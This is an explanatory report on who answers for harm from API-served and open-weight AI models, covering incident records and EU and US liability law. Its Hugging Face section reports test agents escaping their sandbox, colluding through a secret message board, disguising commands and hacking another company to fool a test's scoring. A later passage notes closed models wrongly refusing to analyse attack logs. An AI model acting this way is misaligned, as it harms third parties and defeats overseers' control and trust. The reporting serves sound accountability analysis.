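Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each party should answer for the choices it controlled. Buytaert's example is a model that writes a database command, which runs only if the permissions in the agent program and on the computer, network and database allow it. On this view, the provider answers for how the model behaves, and the home user answers for letting it delete things without asking.

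A user whose agent calls a provider's model is in a similar position to a private pilot talking to air traffic control. The controller can refuse a clearance, but the pilot flies the plane. The provider knows less than the controller, though, because it sees only what the agent sends and may never learn what the agent did with the reply. The user can also switch to another provider, or to a local model, by changing a setting.

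### A file has no number plate

Road enforcement depends on cars being large, visible and registered. In a recall, a carmaker can at least write to the owners. The developer of an open-weight model has no list of the copies, and anyone who has one can make another at almost no cost. If the developer finds a fault, it can publish a better version, but the old copies will still work as before. Hedlin (2026), who opposes a ban on such models, accepts in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that there is no "kill switch". In this respect, a local model is more like the file-sharing software that survived the Grokster ruling than like a car.

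The hardware needed to run a large open model is easier to find than a copy of the model file. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. That is dozens of times the memory of a good home graphics card. Most people who want to run a model that large will have to rent the machines, and Ansari describes proposals for cloud companies to keep records of such customers and help enforce the rules. For now, the most capable open models are more like trucks than family cars, since few individuals can run one. Smaller models already run on laptops and phones, and developers keep finding ways to fit more ability into models of that size.

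Drivers also share the danger of a crash, but if someone uses a local model to defraud a stranger, only the stranger bears the loss. Shavell's account of judgment-proof people therefore fits a reckless AI user better than a reckless driver.

### Accidents and attacks

Almost all the deaths in the transport comparison were accidental. Much of the harm people fear from AI is deliberate, such as fraud, hacking or help with making a biological weapon. Some of the best tools in transport safety don't work on people who mean to do harm. Confidential reporting, for example, depends on people reporting their honest mistakes.

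Averages are also less informative for AI than for driving. Most drivers are fairly similar, so a death rate per mile is a fairly good guide to the risk of the next mile. The rate of deliberate harm from AI depends on a small number of users, and millions of harmless conversations provide little information about them.

People who want to cause harm can also switch to a less careful host. Suppose ten companies host the same model, each with a tenth of the customers, and nine of them install a filter that completely blocks one kind of harm. If the harm is accidental, it falls by 90%, but if it is deliberate, it may hardly fall at all, because the people who want to cause it can go to the tenth company. A careless host can therefore undo much of what careful hosts achieve, whereas a badly run airline doesn't make a well-run one more dangerous to fly on.

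Aviation deals with attackers mainly by screening passengers before they board. Screening treats everyone as a possible threat, and innocent travellers lose time and privacy. A provider that scans every request for signs of crime is doing something similar, so airport security is a better guide to the burdens of scanning than airline maintenance is.

Some harm from local models would still be accidental. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report by the European think tank CFG, cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for their own purposes. Standard tests often missed the change. The car comparison works well here, because an amateur mechanic can damage the brakes while fixing something else and not notice until he needs them.

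### Passenger or driver?

An API provider looks more like a car-hire firm than an airline. A car-hire firm owns the vehicle and checks the customer's licence but leaves the driving to her. An API customer similarly writes the instructions, supplies the data and decides what to do with the answer, whereas an airline passenger has no further say after picking a flight.

The hire firm, however, knows little about what a customer does after driving away. An AI provider processes every request and can refuse one even after answering many others from the same customer. In Kraakman's terms, the hire firm is a bouncer, while the provider can be a chaperone.

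A taxi may be the closest match for a person typing questions into a chatbot. The passenger names the destination, but the driver controls the car and can refuse to help with an apparent crime. Car hire is a closer match for a business that builds its own agents on an API, gives them tools and leaves them to work overnight. An airline's near-total responsibility for its passengers fits the AI provider less well the more the customer directs the system.

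A provider's system can also do harm that no customer asked for. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan of Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models, gives the example of experimental OpenAI models that escaped their test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a site that distributes open-weight models. No user was to blame. The closest transport case is MCAS, the software behind the 737 MAX crashes.

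The airline comparison fits best here, because the company running the system was in the best position to prevent the harm and can stop the system afterwards. A locally run agent could go wrong in the same way, but its owner can stop only his own copy. A fault that every copy shares could look like unrelated mishaps in thousands of homes, much as the General Motors ignition fault looked like unrelated crashes.

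### The case for running models locally

Nearly every power in the first column of the table is also a power over the user. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident who needs help overnight to plan a protest. If she uses a commercial chatbot, the company can read her requests, a government can demand them and a spy can steal them. She may not even be able to open an account, because providers generally want a card from a bank they trust. She would face none of these problems with a model on her own laptop.

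The same argument applies to less dramatic cases, such as a hospital with patient records or a company with trade secrets. Ansari accepts that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a developer's training runs does not. A hosted open model only partly solves the problem, because the host can read the requests instead.

Gladstein, who has spent two years helping activists use AI, concedes that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the personal agents activists need. Unless she can get expensive hardware, a dissident therefore has to choose between a weaker model on her phone, where her data stays private, and a stronger one on someone else's computer.

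Small models are good enough for some jobs, though. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone and needs no signal. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them.

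Independence from a few companies is another reason to run models locally. Kostanyan writes that three providers account for about 88% of US enterprises' API use. His employer competes with them, but the figure comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in one of the three, Anthropic. For Menlo's annual report, *2025*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 American decision-makers, weighted the answers by business size and checked the results against published accounts. They estimated Anthropic's share at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%.

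Those shares approximate spending, and they are now out of date. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) gives Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, or 95% together. Use is less concentrated than spending. Open models are cheaper, so they handle 19% of the tokens but receive only 4% of the money. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* (岳, 2026) reports Menlo's average prices as $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of the tokens would account for about 4% of spending.

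Customers of a dominant provider depend on its prices, rules and uptime. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, airlines with no other aircraft to use had to cancel flights, and a provider that withdraws a model can leave its customers in the same position. The market for open models is also concentrated. Chinese models account for 89% of American enterprises' spending on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone accounts for 61%. But Moonshot can't withdraw weights it has already published, and downloaded copies will keep working, so its customers risk losing only future versions.

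Published weights also allow outsiders to check a developer's safety claims. Kostanyan complains that closed companies design the tests, grade their own work and publish the results. This is partly out of date, since government institutes in Britain and the United States now test closed models too. But those institutes can examine a closed model only as far as its developer allows, and AISI says some of its safety research needs access to the weights.

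Local models can also help defenders. After the July break-in, according to Kostanyan, leading closed models refused to analyse the attack logs because their safeguards misclassified the investigation as hacking. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. But attackers can get the same help from local models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* stresses that no developer can enforce a safeguard once people have downloaded the model.

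### How far behind open-weight models are

Nobody can withdraw open-weight models, and this matters much more because they are months behind closed models rather than years. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general index of ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and looked up when a public closed model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap could be longer.

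AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The July range reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it used fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

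In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on the same network. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies mainly to small, poorly protected systems.

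Later estimates are similar. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimated the cyber gap at six to seven months in October. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the newest Kimi, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while the skills available to anyone with the hardware had improved.

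Kostanyan argues that the risk of an open release depends on how much capability it adds beyond what people can already get. By that measure, an open model that matches a closed one from five months ago adds little. But the release also adds unsupervised access, because the company running the closed model could watch for attacks and ban the attacker, whereas the open model has no such company.

AISI therefore treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similarly capable model that no one supervises. Four to seven months is enough to fix a known flaw in software that one company runs. It is much less useful when millions of people have to update their own equipment, as the Takata airbags that went unrepaired for years suggest.

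## What record do the two kinds of AI have so far?

Nobody can calculate an accident rate for AI. Transport agencies can calculate death rates because they measure both deaths and the distance people travel, but counts of AI incidents are uneven and nobody publishes how much people use AI. The available evidence consists of some well-documented cases, counts of particular harms and a few surveys. It can show whether anyone found the responsible party, how fast the harm stopped and who paid, but it can't show which kind of AI is safer.

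### Why there is no accident rate

The best-known count comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws mainly on news reports. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the database lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The increase could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it or that journalists wrote about it more often.

Usage is even harder to measure. Some providers announce how many customers they have, but nobody knows how much people use downloaded models. Someone may download a model and never run it, or download it once and copy it to a thousand office computers. Counting tokens would not solve the problem, because a token in a birthday poem carries much less risk than one in a command to a hospital's database.

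Even a large official count can be misleading. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects American reports of child abuse imagery, received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had sent most of the 2025 reports after scanning material it had gathered to train its models. So most of the increase came from one company searching its own data, and very little of it is evidence of how much new imagery people were making with AI.

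The published record is biased against API-served AI because providers can catch and report its misuse. Suppose 1,000 people misuse each kind of AI. Providers catch and report 300 of their users, while police and victims identify ten of the people who used local models. The record would then show 30 times as much misuse of API-served AI, even though the same number of people misused each kind. However, providers can also make their record look better than it is, because they usually decide which incidents to publish.

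### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on a test of their hacking ability, which they were taking with their usual safeguards reduced. The case therefore shows how a provider runs its own systems rather than how it supervises its users.

Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it on its own servers and disclosed it on 16 July. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 events but still didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked the attack to its model on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. If someone had carried out the attack with a model running on their own computers, Hugging Face would have had much the same evidence, but no provider could have searched its records and come forward.

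OpenAI could have discovered the problem much sooner. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

- **26 May:** an agent reached the internet without permission during training. A team inside OpenAI noticed behaviour of this kind in late May.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents moving through the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue.
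- **4 July:** the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff closed some of the holes, and testing resumed.
- **11 July:** agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.
- **19 July:** another alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests.

The last alert came 54 days after the first unauthorised access. The people who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' secret message board, although colleagues had seen it in May. The FAA made a similar mistake before the Washington collision, when it had records of 85 near misses but did not act on them.

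OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate with help from another research group, Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, some after recognising that it was outside their task.

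The outside investigators also changed the explanation of the attack. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many agents had been given a task that a mistake had made impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the scoring program.

But OpenAI controlled much of what the investigators could examine. Three people spent a total of six days at the company. OpenAI limited their work to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the later attack on its own network. It could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the removals it notes.

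The evidence was difficult to check, too. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, although they call these agents "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the OpenAI agents had successfully disguised some of their commands. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about the report's wording.

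The NTSB can investigate a crash without the airline's invitation, and the airline doesn't choose the dates. METR has since called for much fuller access after serious incidents. Its requests, listed in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, include running the models again, interviewing staff and searching the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour.

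California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and misled the public about its precautions. He also writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

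That number is more informative than a handful of public cases, but it is not an accident rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tests it ran. An agent that opens a forbidden web page may count the same as one that breaks into another company. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

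Bonta and OpenAI disagree about how the company learned of the attack. Bonta writes that, by the company's own account, it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its own monitoring uncovered the agents' activity and it then notified Hugging Face. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had been transparent and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

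Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change how it works, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the practices he objects to. The penalties would go to public funds, so even a complete victory might not compensate Hugging Face. The remedies OpenAI announced in July were technical, such as repairing the flaws and giving Hugging Face's security team access to its models.

### Grok's images of real people

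OpenAI says it did not understand what its agents were doing, but the problem at X, Elon Musk's social network, was much simpler. In late December 2025, X users began asking the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The research group AI Forensics studied posts from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly. About four-fifths of those people appeared to be women.

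The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports this as at least 23,000 child abuse images, but the figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and some of the images may not be illegal everywhere. Even a large error would leave thousands of images.

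Regulators knew whom to contact. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, wrote to X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok between those dates. By 15 January, X had told Ofcom that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

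X announced a change ten days after Ofcom first wrote to it and about three weeks after the images began to spread, before any regulator had ruled against it. Publicity and the threat of being blocked seem to have worked faster than the legal process. But the change was incomplete. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images when asked, even when the user said the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

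The formal cases have been much slower. In October, nine months after opening its investigation, Ofcom moved to the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law. The European Commission had not reached a decision by early December.

The law also treated the same chatbot differently depending on where people used it. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could investigate images shared on X but not the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. Britain's Online Safety Act generally covers what users share with one another or find through a search, but a private exchange with a chatbot may not count as either.

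EU law had already required X to look for risks of this kind. Vergnolle found that X did not mention Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one it classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An airline can also write a poor risk assessment, but FAA inspectors may visit to check whether its controls work.

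### Banned accounts

Providers' own reports show that they often act against users without waiting for a regulator. Anthropic says it banned about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. These totals show how often the company enforced its rules, but not how much harm the accounts did or how many people used them.

One person can open many accounts, so banning one does little to stop someone who still has the others. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

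The serious cases in these reports are fewer but more useful. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and warned the targets. By then the group had broken into a few of the organisations.

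Ten days is fast for a spying investigation, but some misuse lasts much longer. An Anthropic report from August 2025 describes a Chinese hacker who used Claude during a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure, and a criminal who used it to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. The victims had already suffered losses when Anthropic closed the accounts.

A provider may also see a warning and misjudge it. OpenAI banned a user in June 2025 for violent content but decided the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police. In February 2026, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then discovered that the killer had got around the ban by opening a second account. Nobody can know whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack.

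OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024. Such reports are good evidence that monitoring catches some offenders, but they don't show what share it catches, because companies can't report misuse they fail to notice.

### Abuse imagery from downloaded models

Most of the evidence on local models comes from places where people share what they have made with them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery and gets it removed, examined one dark web forum in September 2023. Users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in a month. The IWF's analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law.

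Most of the offenders used openly available software, according to the IWF. They could download everything they needed and make unlimited images offline, where nobody could detect them. The count therefore includes only images that someone chose to post on that forum.

The problem has since spread to video. The IWF found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Better video models probably explain much of the increase, although analysts can rarely tell which model made a video or where that model ran. In January 2026, the IWF also found forum users sharing criminal images that they said they had made with Grok. The IWF's totals can't be divided precisely between local and API-served AI.

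A 2025 study by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 downloadable add-ons for making images of particular real people. An add-on is a small file that adapts a general image model, and making one can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a home computer. People had downloaded the add-ons almost 15 million times, and 96% of the add-ons depicted women. Many of the creators intended them for sexual images, but the download count doesn't measure how many such images people made.

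Most of these files were on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned add-ons that depict real people. Within weeks, the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them re-uploaded by users to Hugging Face. The ban probably made the files harder for a casual user to find, but Civitai could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

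Withdrawing a whole model has the same limits. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported about 1,000 confirmed abuse images in a huge public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model. The company Runway removed the model from its Hugging Face page in August 2024. By then people had been downloading it for almost two years, and their copies still worked.

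### Catching makers and users

Police do catch people who make abuse imagery on their own computers, usually because they share it. Hugh Nelson, from Bolton in England, used graphics software with an AI function to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images, which he sold online. He offered one to an undercover police officer. In October 2024, a judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison for this and other offences against children.

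In Wisconsin, prosecutors say Steven Anderegg made more than 13,000 images with Stable Diffusion. They found him after Instagram reported that he had sent some to a 15-year-old boy. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, because the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution protects the private possession of obscene material at home. Prosecutors appealed, and the charges of making and sending the images remained.

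In both cases, the suspect's use of an online service gave him away. Someone who makes images and never shows them to anyone is much harder to catch. Such a person does less harm than someone who sells the images, but the children in the original photographs might still consider it harmful.

Websites that run the models for customers are easier to pursue than people who run them locally. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudify" sites in August 2024, after people had visited them 200 million times in six months. Many of these sites used adapted open-weight models. By June 2025, ten were offline or had blocked Californians, and one company, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000. That took ten months, and some of the operators were abroad or anonymous.

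### Exposed home and office servers

A model on someone's own computer is not always private. Ollama, a popular program for running local models, normally accepts requests only from the same machine. If the owner changes that setting without adding a password, anyone on the internet can use the model.

In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Many were on home internet connections. Nearly half were set up to call tools, so an outsider might be able to make the model act on other systems as well as answer questions. An earlier scan by Cisco had found only about 1,100 exposed servers, so the count depends heavily on the method.

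The survey found 201 servers, about one in 900, with standard instructions that removed the models' safety limits. This count leaves out anyone who used a different method and every server whose owner configured it properly, as a careful criminal would, so it is not an estimate of how many owners misuse their models.

No authority can order 175,000 owners to change a setting at once. The surveyors could identify an internet address and often the company that supplied the connection, but that company would have to find and persuade its customer. The owner is usually the first to suffer, because strangers use her computer and electricity. If they use the model to plan a fraud, investigators may trace it to her.

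### Copyright

Copyright owners face a similar problem when a model can reproduce their work. Cooper and colleagues showed in 2025 that Llama 3.1 70B, one of Meta's open-weight models, had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book. A provider that runs the model itself can filter long quotations from its answers, but Meta can't add a filter to copies that have already been downloaded. The publisher also can't see what people do with those copies.

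The publisher can still sue the developer, if it can find a court with jurisdiction. Getty Images sued Stability AI, which developed Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025, the High Court ruled that the model's weights were not an "infringing copy", because they did not store Getty's photographs. A week later, a court in Munich decided that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. A judgment like the German one might stop a company from distributing a model, but it would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

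Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. The settlement concerned pirated books that the company had downloaded, not what Claude wrote for its users. A developer of open-weight models could have owed the same amount for the same conduct. The authors could collect because they had found a company with plenty of money, which most people who copy a book with a local model don't have.

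### The cases compared

| Case | Was the responsible party found? | How fast did the harm stop? | Who paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes, nine days after agents first ran commands on its servers | Within days, when Hugging Face contained it | Nobody yet; California's suit continues |
| Grok images | The company at once; its users are harder to trace | Partly, after about three weeks | No fine yet from Ofcom or the EU |
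| Spying campaign through Claude | The accounts and the suspected sponsor | About ten days after detection | The victims, as far as anyone has reported |
| Nelson's abuse images | Yes, through an undercover officer | His arrest ended his sales, not the spread of copies | Nelson went to prison |
| Add-ons depicting real people | Sometimes the uploader, rarely the user | One site removed them; copies remain | Nobody |
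| Exposed servers | The address, but not always the owner | When each owner changes the setting | Mostly the owners |

API-served AI does better on the first two points. Investigators could name the company in each case, and that company could change what all its users could do with one decision. Companies often responded quickly once they detected a problem, but OpenAI took weeks to recognise its own agents' behaviour, and the Chinese hacker's campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure lasted nine months.

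The local cases in the table are a biased sample, since Nelson is included only because he tried to sell an image to a police officer. The API cases have a different bias. They became public because a provider reported them, a victim noticed or the images appeared on a social network, so the table may be missing quieter failures.

People harmed by operator-run AI have not yet benefited much from its having an operator. Unlike Nelson's victims, the women and children in Grok's pictures can identify a company that could afford to compensate them. But the proceedings against X and OpenAI are mostly about penalties and future conduct. An airline passenger with a $10,000 injury would have a clearer right to payment than anyone harmed by their systems.

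## Who is answerable in law for each kind of AI, and what could change that?

Airline passengers have a right to payment without proof of fault, but people harmed by AI have no comparable right in the European Union or the United States. As of early December 2026, the EU and a few American states have safety laws for the developers of the largest models. Those laws let governments fine developers, but victims seeking compensation still depend on general negligence and product liability law. The EU is about to change its product liability rules.

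### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. These companies must keep technical documentation for regulators, give businesses the information they need to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

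Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but not from the other two. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it makes some users get separate commercial permission. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably wouldn't qualify, because it requires this of certain hosting businesses.

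The exemption does not apply to a model that poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not it publishes the weights.

Someone who modifies a model can take on a developer's duties for the modification. The guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a home graphics card doing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than a thousand years to reach it. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that computation, so the rule will almost never apply to people who do it. The Act also exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes.

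### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI, as a product. A person who suffers injury, property damage or the loss of private data must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technical evidence is too difficult for the victim to obtain and the claim is likely to be right.

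The directive leaves out free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a student who publishes a model as a hobby is exempt. If a company builds the student's model into something it sells, the company is liable for the defects. No court has yet decided whether a business that gives its weights away to attract customers for its paid services is supplying them commercially. It is also unclear which rules cover a file that a developer published before 9 December and a user downloads later.

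The Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. National law still governs those claims.

### State laws in the US

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for copying and modification, so it covers large developers that publish weights.

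The penalties are small for companies of this size. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, puts the caps in the three state laws at $1 million to $3 million. A federal draft from June would have allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, or $90 million for a violation that lasted three months. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the money doesn't go to victims.

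Another California law, AB 316, does help victims. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, though victims must still prove the rest of their case.

### Three bills in Congress

Three bills on advanced AI are pending in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. In July, *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the June draft harmful on balance because it overrode so many of these laws. A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would have done the same.

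| Bill | Main requirement | Does it reach developers who publish weights? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Safety frameworks and independent assessment, with no binding federal safety standards | Yes in the July text, if the developer is large enough |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Probably, because publishing weights is a form of release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing and safety standards, with developer liability for some harm | Probably, for the same reason |

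The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the clearest about weights. It defines "deploy" much as California does, and lists releasing weights as an example of a change that may require a new risk assessment. Its duty to publish and follow a safety framework applies only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so a developer that trained a capable model cheaply could publish it without meeting that duty. Rep. Lori Trahan, a cosponsor of the July bill, has since put forward a revised version.

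The effect of MONITOR and SAFE would depend largely on how the final text defines release. A draft statute by the former White House adviser Dean Ball lists open-weights release, hosted inference and on-device distribution separately, so that a regulator could tell them apart.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on compensation. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which seems to include the Hugging Face break-in. It would probably not cover a fraud that a user ordered. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also proposes emergency authority to stop dangerous models. An emergency order could shut down a provider's or a host's service within hours, but it would not affect downloaded copies.

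Bills will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think states may still move faster than Congress.

### One injury, two routes

Suppose a man who wants revenge on his former landlord tells an AI agent to break into the controls of the building's boiler, and a tenant suffers burns that cost her $600,000. The table compares her legal position if he used a provider's API with her position if he downloaded a model whose safeguards a stranger had removed.

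| Possible defendant | API-served model | Downloaded, modified model |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker | Account and payment records may identify him | Police must rely on traces in the building's network or on his own computer |
| The company running the model | The provider, if reasonable care would have stopped the attack | None, because he ran it himself |
| The model's developer | Usually the same company | Possible, if it should have foreseen the removal of the safeguards |
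| The person who removed the safeguards | None | Possible, but often anonymous |
| The site that distributed the file | None | Largely protected in the US, and in the EU until it knows the content is illegal |
| The landlord or the maker of the boiler controls | Possible, if their security was poor | The same |

The attacker is plainly liable in both cases. But he may have little money, and liability insurance normally excludes deliberate harm.

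Under American negligence law, the tenant would have to show that the provider owed a duty to a stranger, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that such care would have prevented the attack. The provider would answer that the attacker's crime, not its service, caused her burns. Her best evidence would be in the provider's records, which a court could order it to produce. If they showed that the provider had ignored several warnings about this customer, she would have a strong argument that the crime was foreseeable. The provider could reply that banning him would only have sent him to a downloadable model, a reply that becomes more plausible as open models improve.

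She might also argue that the model was a defective product. American courts have not resolved whether AI is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, but the parties settled before an appeals court could rule. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill described in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), would class AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care.

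If the attacker used the downloaded model, the tenant has no provider to sue. The developer can argue that it released the model with safeguards, and that one stranger removed them and another used the model to attack the boiler. The tenant can reply that everyone in the field knows safeguards are easy to remove, but she then has to say what the developer should have done instead. The answer may be that it should not have published the model, and a court might hesitate to decide that in a case about one boiler.

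In Europe, the new directive would mean she didn't have to prove that the provider was careless. She would still have to show a defect, and a model isn't defective merely because a criminal found it useful. Her claim against the developer of the downloaded model would probably fail if the defect came from the later modification. The person who modified the model would count as a manufacturer only if he acted commercially.

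In both cases, her most promising claim may be against the landlord or the maker of the boiler controls, if one of them left a default password in place. They are easy to find and probably insured, and the law on unsafe buildings and equipment is much older than the law on AI.

The result changes if the injury was an accident. Suppose the man only asked his agent to lower the heating in his own flat, and it broke into the boiler controls to do so. He might have been careless to give it so much access, and in California he could not use the agent's autonomy as a defence. The SAFE AI Act would let the tenant sue the developer of the API-served model. If the agent ran on a downloaded copy that someone had modified, the court would first have to decide whose model it was.

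### One liable operator, as in nuclear law

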